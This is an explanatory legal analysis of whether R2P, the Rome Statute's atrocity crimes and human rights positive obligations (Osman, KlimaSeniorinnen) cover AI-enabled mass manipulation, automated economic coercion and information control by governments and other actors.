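# Do duties to protect populations cover AI-enabled manipulation, economic coercion and information control?

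## The duties to protect populations and the AI-enabled harms in question

The responsibility to protect (R2P) is a commitment states made at the United Nations in 2005 to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. UN officials call these four atrocity crimes. States also owe people protection under the Genocide Convention, human rights treaties and the rules that govern how countries treat one another.

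Governments drew up most of these duties with massacres, deportations and wars in mind. Governments, companies and armed groups can now use artificial intelligence to harm very large numbers of people without physical force, by deceiving a population, cutting off its money, or controlling what it reads and says. Whether a duty covers such a harm depends on what states promised, how much of that promise is law, and what kind of harm is at issue.

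### The 2005 commitment

Heads of state and government adopted the commitment at the 2005 World Summit, in paragraphs 138 to 140 of the Summit Outcome (General Assembly resolution 60/1). In paragraph 138, each state accepted a responsibility to protect its own populations from the four crimes and to prevent those crimes and incitement to them. Incitement is the only kind of speech the paragraphs mention.

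In paragraph 139, other countries accepted a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means, through the UN, to help protect populations from the same crimes. They also declared themselves ready to take collective action through the Security Council, including under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force. This readiness applies only if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people. The text does not define "manifestly". Even when both conditions are met, the Council decides "on a case-by-case basis", so states did not promise to act in any given case. In paragraph 140, states also expressed support for the Secretary-General's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide.

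Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, arranged these promises into three pillars in his 2009 report, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*. Pillar one is a state's duty to its own population, including people who are not its nationals. Pillar two is outside help, which may come from other states, regional organisations, civil society or private companies. Pillar three is a timely collective response when a state is manifestly failing to protect its population. Ban set no order among the pillars, and he complained that people understood pillar three too narrowly, as a choice between doing nothing and using force. As a counterexample, he cited Kenya, where outside efforts after a disputed election helped to avoid further bloodshed in early 2008.

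Ban also said that the commitment applies only to the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise". He thought that extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 agreement. He called the right approach "narrow and deep", meaning that it covers few crimes but uses every available tool to prevent them. Whether states should now extend the commitment is a separate question from whether it already covers a particular harm.

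R2P is a political commitment, not a treaty, but the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* explains that it rests on legal obligations states already had. Under treaties and customary law, states must prevent and punish genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The fourth crime R2P covers, ethnic cleansing, is not a separate offence in international law, though the acts involved may amount to one of the other three. A state that ignores paragraph 138 therefore breaks a political commitment and often breaks these older legal rules as well. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 goes further, giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state in the face of the same three crimes.

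The commitment is still in use. In April 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, restated it in the United Nations' *Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), and 56 member states belong to a group of friends of R2P. Guterres wrote that the commitment also applies in situations short of armed conflict, which matters for harms that involve no fighting. He listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that now feature in conflicts, and he described disinformation, hate speech and incitement as tools of conflict that endanger civilians. A year earlier, in the United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2025), he had written that some actors exploit technology to spread dehumanisation and incitement, and that these are "conducive to atrocity crimes". Both passages treat technology as raising the risk of the four crimes, without adding a fifth.

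### Rwanda, Kosovo and the 2001 commission

R2P came out of two opposite failures in the 1990s. In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide, but the Council refused to take the necessary action. A year later, UN forces failed to stop the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia. In 1999, NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Council's approval. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, asked how the world should respond to "a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica" if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. To answer him, the Canadian government set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, chaired by Gareth Evans of Australia and Mohamed Sahnoun of Algeria. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), drew on the diplomat Francis Deng's idea of "sovereignty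 as responsibility", which holds that a state has the first duty to protect its people, and that if it cannot or will not do so, the duty passes to other states.

The commissioners thought that large-scale loss of life could justify military intervention, with or without genocidal intent, and they included natural and environmental catastrophes that a state was unable or unwilling to handle. They did not accept systematic racial discrimination or the mass jailing of political opponents as grounds for force if these stopped short of killing or ethnic cleansing, though they wrote that sanctions might suit such cases. In 2005, states left out the catastrophes and limited the commitment to the four crimes.

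### Other duties to protect

Parties to the Genocide Convention of 1948 must prevent genocide as well as refrain from committing it. In 2020 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya minority.

Human rights law requires a state not to harm people and also to take steps to protect them. The duties to protect, called positive obligations, can apply even when the danger does not come from a human being. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2008 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a natural disaster triggered the duty to protect life, and applies the same reasoning to AI.

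States also owe duties to each other. A state must address threats to life that arise on its territory and strike people in another country. It must also refrain from prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that state is entitled to decide freely.

Many of these obligations require an actor to do what it reasonably can to prevent a harm, even if it does not succeed. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights applied it to artificial intelligence in a 2026 report to the Human Rights Council. García Salamanca writes in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the report stands out because it treats human rights due diligence as an obligation of states, rooted in general international law, and not merely as a compliance tool for companies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the broader claim that people already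 have a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI. It bases this claim on the rights to life and security and on the protection of groups against mass murder, so the argument is strongest for lethal harms and needs more support to cover others.

### What makes a harm non-kinetic

A non-kinetic harm is one that a person or system causes without physical force, though deaths or injuries may follow. Because the definition concerns only the means, non-kinetic harms can have very different effects on people. Patients suffocate if an intruder's software shuts down a hospital's oxygen supply, whereas a false announcement that keeps half a district away from the polls deprives people of their vote without physically hurting them.

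Lawyers have argued over this most closely in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, where civilians' protection depends partly on whether a cyber operation counts as an "attack". Under Denmark's position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to cause injury, death or physical damage. Substantial destruction counts even if it is a foreseeable secondary effect.

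Other governments go further. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, divided national positions and scholarship into a restrictive reading, which requires physical harm, and an expansive one, which also counts a "loss of functionality". On the expansive reading, a payment network that stops working has suffered an attack even if every machine in it is intact. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also disagreed. According to UNICRI's *The application of international humanitarian law to non-kinetic cyber operations* (2026), they accepted that an act without physical force can be an act of violence if its consequences are violent, but only some of them would count severe corruption of data. Critics of the stricter view argue that a test of physical effects does not account for the strategic purpose of many modern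 operations.

This law of attack applies only in armed conflict, so it cannot settle a peacetime case, but its distinction between means and results is still useful there. An assessor who records them separately avoids dismissing a harm because nobody fired a shot, or treating a harm as violent because the technology behind it is alarming.

### The three harms

Mass manipulation means influencing the beliefs or choices of very many people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. For example, someone might fake a recording of a health minister admitting that a minority has poisoned a city's water, then use an automated system to reword the message for each recipient and send it to a million phones in one evening. This would be mass manipulation even if no riot followed. A campaign that argues its case openly is not mass manipulation, even if the argument is one-sided. The Harvard Ash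 Center's *Weaponized AI* describes related possibilities, such as deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) that fabricate a diplomatic crisis or cause panic among civilians.

Automated economic coercion is the use of automated systems to cut off, or threaten to cut off, money, work, goods or services in order to punish people or force them to act a certain way. For example, a government could run facial recognition on protest footage, match the faces to its welfare database, and stop payments to everyone it identifies until they sign a loyalty pledge. A faulty benefits program that rejects valid claims can ruin families and may breach their rights, but it isn't coercion because it lacks that purpose. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the UN rights office counts automated denial of public services among the risks of AI.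 That category is broader than coercion because it can include errors as well as punishment.

Information control means restricting what a population can learn, say or send, through blocking, filtering, shutdowns or surveillance. For example, an interior ministry might switch off mobile internet in a province on the eve of a march and use software to scan the messages that still get through. This harm has a long history. CADE's *Amnesty International report points to growing role of AI and platforms* describes authorities in several countries who used shutdowns and online monitoring during unrest. Companies also play a part. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* reports that Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, examined in June 2026 how state power and large technology companies interact.

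The same people may suffer manipulation, economic coercion and information control at once. An internet shutdown can prevent people from answering a false rumour, and so can a threat to their income. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a scenario in which disinformation, the concentration of wealth and power, and other harms from AI worsen one another until they cause or amount to a catastrophe that none would have produced alone. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a reason to examine the harms together after examining each by itself.

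### What AI adds

Governments censored newspapers, blacklisted workers and broadcast lies long before they had computers. AI changes how much of this a small group can do. A propaganda office that once wrote a single leaflet for a whole country can now send every reader a different message, aimed at that reader's fears, at little extra cost. The Harvard Ash Center stresses that AI has lowered the barriers to misinformation campaigns and large-scale fraud, so that these no longer require the resources of a state. Speed also matters because it leaves less time for a correction or a court order. Guterres warned the General Assembly in July 2026 that hate speech and disinformation online now spread "in an instant" (*Amid Rise in Conflicts, Impunity for International Law Violations*), though he was speaking of online media in general and not only of AI.

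AI may also reduce the number of people who could refuse an order. To remove a hundred thousand families from a welfare roll by hand, a ministry needs clerks, supervisors and bank staff, and any of them might object, stall or call a journalist. With an automated system, it may need only one official and a few engineers. This is an inference from how offices work, and the effect is harder to measure than cost or speed. On the related problem of blame, Guterres observed in the 2025 United Nations report on R2P that it can be difficult to tell who is responsible for deploying an AI system on the battlefield, and that this may encourage people to use one.

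The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) points out that digital tools can also help protect populations by documenting early warning signs and strengthening human rights monitoring. The use of AI is not an element of any of the four crimes. AI matters to an assessment because it can make a harm more severe, more widespread or more likely, and can change who is in a position to stop it.

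### The order of an assessment

An assessor can take the questions in a fixed order, leaving the response until last, because a government that starts out wanting to block a platform or sanction a rival will usually find a harm to justify it. In 2001, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty took a similar approach to military force, treating the gravity of the harm, the evidence for it, the authority to act and the proportionality of the means as separate matters.

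1. Which duty might cover the harm? The candidates are R2P, the duty to prevent genocide, positive obligations under human rights law, and the duties between states. More than one may apply to the same facts, and a harm that fails one test may pass another.
2. What threshold does that duty set? The threshold is the level of severity, scale and probability at which the duty begins to require action.
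3. What evidence shows that the harm reaches the threshold? Proof that a campaign or a system exists is not yet proof of what it did to people.
4. Who must act? It may be the government of the people affected, the state from whose territory the harm comes, other states acting through the UN, or a company that a government has to regulate.
5. With what response? The answer depends on the duty, since a positive obligation may call for a law or an inspection, while only the Security Council can authorise force under R2P.

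## Testing a harm against the four atrocity crimes

States named four crimes in the 2005 commitment but did not define them. Definitions usually come from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). Like R2P, the Statute covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but it adds aggression and has no separate entry for ethnic cleansing. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) notes that the Statute's crimes also exist under older treaties and customary law, and that many states have written some or all of them into national legislation. The definitions are therefore useful even for a country that never joined the Court.

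Criminal courts use these definitions to convict individuals after the fact, but R2P is meant to protect people beforehand. An assessor therefore doesn't need a defendant or proof to a criminal standard, but still needs to match existing or likely facts to every element of at least one crime.

### The ICC Prosecutor's policy

In December 2025, the ICC's Office of the Prosecutor published its Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute. These are crimes in the Statute that someone commits, or helps another person commit, by digital means. According to the American Society of International Law, this was the first major policy by an international prosecuting authority on how new technologies affect its work. The policy shows how prosecutors read the Statute, but it does not bind the judges, who have yet to consider the subject in detail. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court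 (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that no publicly known ICC case focuses on such crimes.

ICC prosecutors read the Rome Statute as technology-neutral and ask whether conduct meets the elements of a crime, whatever tool a person used. The Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, a consultation text from March 2025, expressly included AI among digital means, and ASIL reports that the final policy also addresses AI's potential to facilitate international crimes. According to GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*, the Office promised to treat such cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" and to pursue facilitators as well as perpetrators.

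The policy leaves ordinary cybercrime to national law. Hacking, fraud and identity theft fall outside the Court's jurisdiction unless they form part of a Statute crime or facilitate one. If a gang uses cloned voices to empty the bank accounts of a million pensioners, the number of victims does not bring the fraud within the Court's jurisdiction. If a militia then buys the stolen records and uses the addresses to find and kill members of one ethnic group, the theft has facilitated an atrocity crime, though the gang's guilt would depend on what it knew.

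Permission under national law is not a defence. In its draft, the Office wrote that intrusive electronic surveillance could amount to persecution even if domestic law allowed it. The Statute's wording supports that view, because the test for persecution is whether a deprivation of rights is contrary to international law. The draft also covered software that works as its owner intended, such as a program that assigns military targets automatically. Both points matter because governments often pass a law or decree before they restrict information or stop payments, and then use their own systems to do it.

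### Crimes against humanity: the attack and the policy behind it

Under article 7 of the Statute, a person commits a crime against humanity by carrying out a listed act as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, while knowing of the attack. The listed acts include murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, imprisonment, torture, sexual violence, persecution and "other inhumane acts".

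In article 7, an "attack" is a course of conduct in which people commit listed acts many times, in line with the policy of a state or organisation. It need not be military, it can happen in peacetime, and a government can direct it at its own population. The word has a different meaning in humanitarian law.

Non-kinetic harms are difficult to classify as an attack because an attack must consist of listed acts, and the list does not include deceiving voters, freezing wages or blocking websites. A false story that reaches fifty million phones is widespread in the everyday sense, but it counts towards an attack only if spreading it amounts to persecution or another listed act.

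Digital conduct can also be part of a larger attack that includes killings or mass imprisonment, in which case the digital conduct itself can be small in scale. In an example from the Office's draft, an operation that kills only a few people still qualifies as murder under article 7 because it belongs to a wider attack. The Office accepted that an attack could in principle be entirely digital, but thought a mixture of digital and physical acts more likely.

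The Statute also requires a policy to commit the attack, although Wilmshurst and colleagues find it less clear that customary law does. This requirement excludes unconnected acts by individuals. The policy may be that of a state or of an organisation with the resources and capacity to carry out such an attack. In suitable cases, the Office would count hacker groups and corporations as such organisations. AI could bring smaller groups within this definition by increasing their capacity.

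Information control can help to prove that a state policy lay behind alleged crimes. In 2011, the ICC Prosecutor sought arrest warrants for the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and Abdullah al-Senussi, alleging murder and persecution. Access Now's *Internet and telecommunications shutdowns in the assessment of international crimes* (2024) uses the case to show how shutdowns can be considered when assessing such crimes. *Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, lists what persuaded the judges. Officials had targeted journalists, repeatedly blocked Al-Jazeera and Al-Hurra, disrupted internet and telephone services, and confiscated laptops, cameras and phones at checkpoints. From this and other evidence, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that a state policy existed, which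 is the standard for an arrest warrant and lower than the one for a conviction. The alleged crimes were still murder and persecution, and the censorship was evidence of the policy behind them.

### Persecution

Persecution is the listed act that best fits harm without physical force. It means intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of the group they belong to. The group may share a political position, race, nationality, ethnicity, culture, religion or gender. The prohibition of persecution therefore protects political opponents, who are not a protected group under the law of genocide.

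The rights listed in the Office's draft include life, health, food, water, free expression, privacy and participation in public affairs. As an example, the Office described a campaign against an ethnic and religious group that involves electronic surveillance of every aspect of its members' daily lives. The campaign resembles what critics accuse China of doing in Xinjiang. ARTICLE 19 wanted the Office to name biometric and AI-enabled surveillance in a different passage of the draft, on surveillance that domestic law may allow.

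The government that matches protest footage to a welfare database and stops people's payments until they sign a loyalty pledge is a plausible case. The victims share a political position, or officials think they do, and the pledge is good evidence that they lost the money because of it. The deprivation is severe if they can no longer buy food, but less clearly severe if they lose a minor allowance.

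An internet shutdown is harder to classify as persecution because it cuts off everyone in an area, but it comes closer if officials chose the area because a minority lives there. Manipulation seldom takes away a right by itself, but a campaign that sends false polling dates to one ethnic group could deprive its members of their right to take part in public affairs.

Many non-kinetic campaigns would fail the Statute's further requirement that persecution be connected with another listed act or another crime within the Court's jurisdiction. The Office cites the Court's 2024 judgment in the Al Hassan case for the view that this requires only a factual link between the persecution as a whole and at least one such act, so prosecutors need not match every blocked account to a killing. If police are also jailing the protesters who lost their benefits, wrongful imprisonment could provide the link.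 If a government only stops payments and deletes posts, there is no link unless the consequences are grave enough to count as a listed act themselves.

### Extermination and other inhumane acts

Extermination is mass killing, whether direct or indirect. The Statute's definition includes deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy part of a population, for instance by denying people food and medicine. Automated economic coercion could take this form if a government programmed a ration-card system to reject every card from a rebellious district, knowing that the inhabitants had no other source of food.

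The inhabitants need not belong to a particular ethnic or religious group, and no link to another crime is needed. But people must die on a large scale, and someone must have intended the conditions that killed them. A ration system that breaks down after a faulty update does not qualify, though officials who notice the deaths and leave it running may face a different charge.

"Other inhumane acts" is a residual category for conduct similar in nature and gravity to the other acts on the list. The perpetrator must intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or to mental or physical health. The Office's draft suggested that hacking and publishing people's most sensitive medical records, such as those on psychological or reproductive treatment, might well meet this test. ARTICLE 19 adds that a 2021 report by a council of legal advisers included "cyber torture", a term from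 former UN torture expert Nils Melzer, among conduct that could be a crime against humanity.

This category is the most open to new kinds of harm, and so the easiest to stretch. The Office acknowledged that criminal law cannot be extended by analogy, because people must be able to know in advance what is a crime. Confusion, anger and loss of trust in public institutions, even across a whole country, are not similar in gravity to torture or enslavement. A stronger case would be a security service that tries to break up a protest movement by sending thousands of mothers synthetic videos of their missing sons under torture, and causes lasting mental injury.

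### Genocide

A person commits genocide by carrying out one of five acts with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, taking measures to prevent births within the group, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. This definition does not cover political groups, although Wilmshurst and colleagues name a few countries, including Colombia, Ethiopia and Poland, whose national law extends the definition to other groups.

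A flood of fabricated threats and recordings could cause serious mental harm. Disabling a region's electricity and water, or programming a welfare system to refuse food and medicine to a minority, could impose destructive conditions of life. Wilmshurst and colleagues accept that people could commit all five acts by digital means, and the Office noted in its draft that the means of destruction need not be physical. In the same draft, however, the Office considered it unlikely, at least for now, that anyone would commit a genocide solely or mainly by digital means.

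Intent is usually the harder element of genocide to establish. The perpetrator must intend to destroy the group physically or biologically, and must choose the victims because they belong to it. A government may use AI to censor a minority's language, rewrite its history and press its children to assimilate. This is not genocide under the Convention if the government aims to absorb the group into the majority, though it may be persecution. The same measures can be evidence of genocidal intent if the government wants the group to die out.

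Officials seldom state such an aim openly, so courts may infer it from the circumstances. A social-media campaign against the group can support the inference. A court does not have to find a large number of deaths.

### Incitement to genocide

Direct and public incitement to genocide is the only way speech alone can be an atrocity crime. It is an offence even if no genocide follows. Prosecutors must show that the speaker intended to destroy the group, addressed the public and called for genocidal acts, but not that the words caused anything. Hate speech without such a call is not enough. Wilmshurst and colleagues add that liking, sharing or hosting other people's posts may also be relevant, and that the speaker's status and reach affect the assessment.

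The leading example is the case of Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped to run Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, a Rwandan station that in 1994 promoted hatred of the Tutsi minority and called for its extermination. Radio was then an important source of news in Rwanda and a centre of social life. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted Nahimana of direct and public incitement to commit genocide, in a case that ended on appeal in 2007. Researchers have since tried to measure how much violence the broadcasts caused, but a conviction for incitement does not require proof that they caused any.

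This rule suits AI-enabled campaigns, whose effects are often hard to trace. If someone instructs a system to write a million personal messages urging readers to kill their neighbours from a minority, the offence can be complete when the messages reach the public. Most mass manipulation doesn't call for killing. The faked recording of a health minister admitting that a minority has poisoned a city's water may endanger that minority, but it contains no call to destroy anyone. An assessor would need evidence that its makers meant it as such a call and that the audience would understand it that way.

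R2P is wider than criminal law on incitement. In 2005, states promised to prevent incitement to all four crimes, whereas the Rome Statute makes incitement a separate offence only for genocide. A person who urges others to commit a crime against humanity is liable at the ICC only as a participant in that crime, for example by inducing it. A broadcast that calls for the expulsion of a minority may therefore fall under the 2005 commitment before any court could convict the broadcaster.

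### War crimes and ethnic cleansing

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Many war crimes also require an "attack" in the humanitarian-law sense. Wilmshurst and colleagues report that, in its final policy, the Office counts a digital operation as an attack if its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include death, injury or damage to civilian objects. The Office has not taken a view on whether data alone can be a civilian object. If a hostile army deletes the database of state pension recipients, prosecutors have a clear basis for treating the deletion as an attack only if it could lead to death, injury or physical damage.

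Other war crimes do not require an attack. Digital operations that disrupt food production, drinking water or aid agencies can count as starving civilians as a method of warfare. On the draft's reading, intent to starve is enough, even if nobody goes hungry. Publishing humiliating images of prisoners or the dead can also be a war crime. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* cites prosecutions in Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany of fighters who posed with mutilated bodies in Iraq or Syria. Mass manipulation and censorship are much harder to bring under these rules unless they physically endanger civilians.

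Ethnic cleansing usually means forcing an ethnic or religious group out of an area. An assessor has to test whether the underlying acts amount to deportation, persecution, murder or another crime. All three harms could contribute. A ministry might stop a minority's wages, spread false warnings that a massacre is coming, and block the channels that could correct the warnings, until most families leave the province.

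### Free-expression criticisms and the final policy

Civil liberties groups broadly welcomed the draft policy but feared it could be used to punish speech as well as atrocities. ARTICLE 19 objected to a passage on offences against the Court's proceedings, in which the Office quoted a warning about "disinformation campaigns" against the ICC. It wanted any suggestion of prosecuting such campaigns removed, because the term is too broad, covers speech that human rights law protects, and could extend to criticism of the Court. It also objected to an offer to support national efforts against "harmful" uses of cyberspace, since governments have used vague cybercrime laws against journalists and activists.

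ARTICLE 19 wanted the policy to go further on information control. It asked the Office to include communication shutdowns among its examples of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, arguing that people in a war may need information to survive. This is consistent with its request that prosecutors be more cautious about speech, because both requests protect free expression.

*Joint Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025), by the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and its Latin American counterpart Derechos Digitales, proposed that prosecutors judge incitement by the test in the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of UN-backed standards on hate speech. The groups list its six factors as the speaker, the intent, the content, the context, the likelihood of harm and the form of the communication. Prosecutors would pursue only speech reasonably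 likely, in its setting, to prompt imminent genocidal violence, which would protect harsh political opinion about a war. But it would be a poor test for R2P as a whole, because outside help is most useful before violence is imminent. An assessor can apply the strict test before calling a speaker a criminal and still treat less direct propaganda as a warning sign.

The two groups also wanted the Office to state that merely hosting other people's content is different from building a tool to target victims. Otherwise, companies might delete anything doubtful, including evidence. The groups pointed out that after YouTube tightened its automated filter for extremist content in 2017 and 2018, it removed more than 206,000 videos of the war in Syria. Researchers had already authenticated at least 381 of these as showing air strikes on hospitals.

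The final policy met some of these requests. The draft cited the Statute's human rights clause but did not include human rights among the Office's guiding principles. ASIL reports that the final version lists conformity with internationally recognised human rights among them. ARTICLE 19 also complained that the draft treated companies mainly as sources of help. Under the final text's passage on commercial activity, reproduced in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute serious international crimes* (2025), prosecutors may contact a company they believe is involved in a crime, put it on notice, and urge it to stop. This is close to the change ARTICLE 19 sought, although the Court still cannot try a corporation.

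CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse* describes provisions for preserving data early and a warning that deliberately destroying it can be an offence. These provisions address the loss of evidence, but they don't remove a platform's incentive to delete data first. Derechos Digitales and EFF had also wanted data to count as a civilian object in war, but the Office stayed neutral on that question. Digital Watch's examples of offences against the Court in the final policy involve digital interference with evidence, witnesses and proceedings.

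### Criminal intent and autonomous systems

Only human beings can commit crimes under the Rome Statute, so an AI system cannot be guilty, but a developer, programmer, operator or commander who uses one as a tool can be. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge by default. For murder, the person must mean to kill or be aware that death will follow in the ordinary course of events. Genocide also requires the aim of destroying a group, and persecution requires a discriminatory reason. A few crimes require less than intent. For example, Wilmshurst and colleagues note that recklessness is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians under customary law.

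The design of a digital tool can show what its makers intended. Wilmshurst and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers built it to affect industrial control systems, so they could not plausibly claim the damage was accidental. By the same reasoning, an instruction in welfare software to reject applicants with surnames common in one minority would be strong evidence against whoever wrote or approved it.

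Other tools escape their users' control. NotPetya, another piece of malware, seems to have been aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, but it spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries.

AI makes unintended harm more likely, because the people who run a system may be unable to predict or explain what it does. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe an operator who has little time to approve a list of supposed military networks and no way to check how the AI compiled it. If the system then strikes a civilian network, the operator is unlikely to be guilty of attacking civilian objects, because they neither intended nor foresaw that strike. If a system acts without any human decision to use violence, it is uncertain whether an "attack" has taken place.

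The Office said in its draft that it would resolve such cases under the ordinary rules on intent, knowledge and mistake. A working group of the ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the Court, thought this approach was not enough for semi-autonomous or opaque systems. It asked how the rules on accomplices and commanders would apply when AI influences human decisions. ASIL reports that in the final policy the Office recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility.

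Command responsibility cannot fill the gap by itself. It makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates committed, and software cannot commit a crime. If nobody in the chain of command had the necessary state of mind, there is no underlying crime for which the commander could be liable.

Intent can, however, develop while a system is running. Suppose a ministry buys software to detect benefit fraud, and the software wrongly learns to associate one minority's addresses with cheating. It cuts off benefits to 40,000 families. No official has yet committed an atrocity crime. Then doctors report that children are dying for lack of medicine and that nearly all of them belong to the minority. If the minister reads the reports and orders the system to continue, prosecutors could argue that the minister knows more deaths will follow. The minister could then be guilty of murder or extermination,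 if the other elements are present. Genocide would still require an aim to destroy the minority.

An assessor should record when officials learned of the harm, who could have stopped it, and what they decided. If nobody intended the harm or knew it would follow, it generally falls outside the four crimes, however many people it hurts. Any duty to stop it must come from another body of law, such as human rights law, which can require protection even when there is no culprit.

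### How the three harms fit the legal routes

Persecution, other inhumane acts and extermination also require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and, under the Statute, a policy behind it. The table covers only cases where a person with the necessary intent is responsible.

| Route | What it requires | Which harms could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persecution | Severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of group identity, with a factual link to another listed act or crime | Economic coercion or information control aimed at a group; manipulation if it takes away a right, such as the vote |
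| Other inhumane acts | Great suffering or serious injury to body or health, similar in gravity to the other listed acts | Economic coercion that causes grave suffering; manipulation designed to cause serious mental injury; information control in extreme cases, such as deliberately cutting off emergency calls |
| Extermination | Mass killing, including through living conditions calculated to destroy part of a population | Economic coercion that withholds food or medicine; information control as a contributing measure |
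| Genocide through serious mental harm | Serious mental harm to members of a protected group, with intent to destroy the group | Manipulation, in rare cases |
| Genocide through conditions of life | Conditions calculated to destroy a protected group physically, with intent to destroy it | Economic coercion that withholds essentials; information control as a contributing measure |
| Direct and public incitement to genocide | A public call for genocidal acts, with genocidal intent; no genocide need follow | Manipulation whose messages contain such a call |
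| War crimes | An armed conflict, a connection to it, and the elements of a specific crime | Economic coercion that starves civilians; information control that disables hospitals or emergency services; manipulation only rarely |
| Ethnic cleansing | No elements of its own; the assessor tests deportation, persecution and other underlying crimes | Any of the three, if it helps to force a group out of an area |

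## Testing a harm against human rights law and the duties between states

The 40,000 families who lost their benefits to faulty fraud-detection software can bring a human rights case even if no official committed an atrocity crime, but they would have to show that the state breached its obligations. If the harm came from abroad, their government might also have a claim against another state.

The two main global human rights treaties date from 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life, privacy, thought, expression and political participation, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects food, health, work and social security. An assessor should check which treaties a state has ratified, because China has not ratified the first and the United States has not ratified the second. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*,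 written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies both covenants, including their positive obligations, to AI agents (systems that can act without continuous human oversight).

Much of the detailed case law on positive obligations comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. Its judgments do not bind countries outside the Council, but they show how judges turn a general right into a duty to act.

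### The Osman test

In 1988, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed a series of warning signs. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court held that a state violates the right to life by failing to stop a private attacker if three conditions are met:

1. There was a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person or people.
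2. The authorities knew of that risk or ought to have known of it.
3. They failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have averted it.

The judges added that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. They found no violation of the right to life, because the police did not have enough information to know that the teacher was about to kill.

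The test is the same whatever the origin of the danger. If the faked recording of a health minister leads people to share a minority family's address and plan an attack for that night, police who see the messages must act, even if the makers of the recording never called for violence. Later judges also applied the duty where officials could not have known the victims' names. *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned the 2004 school siege at Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. The court found a violation partly because officials had fairly specific advance warning of an attack in the area and did too little to prevent it.

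The Osman test is less useful when a system harms people gradually or when nobody can foresee whom it will hurt. For dangerous activities, judges impose an earlier duty to regulate. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, about two years after experts had warned of the danger. The court held that a state must have rules for licensing and supervising such activities and must inform people who live near them.

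*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* extends the right to life to AI's threat to human survival. It favours human rights courts because they already have the power to hear complaints, as climate campaigners have found. The argument relies on the right to life, so it does not help people when only their votes or incomes are at risk.

### KlimaSeniorinnen and harm to a whole population

Climate change and mass manipulation pose a similar legal problem because both expose a whole population and make it hard to trace one person's injury to one cause. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women and four individual women complained that weak climate policy left them exposed to dangerous heatwaves. The Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated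 the right to private and family life. It held that this right includes effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. It did not decide whether the right to life also applied.

The judges made it difficult for individuals to bring such a case. A person had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, and none of the four women did. The association, though, could sue on behalf of its members. It did not have to prove that Swiss emissions had caused a particular heatwave, only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. Switzerland had considerable freedom to choose its policies, but much less in deciding whether to set and meet adequate goals. It lost largely because it had not set a quantified limit on its remaining emissions and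 had missed earlier targets.

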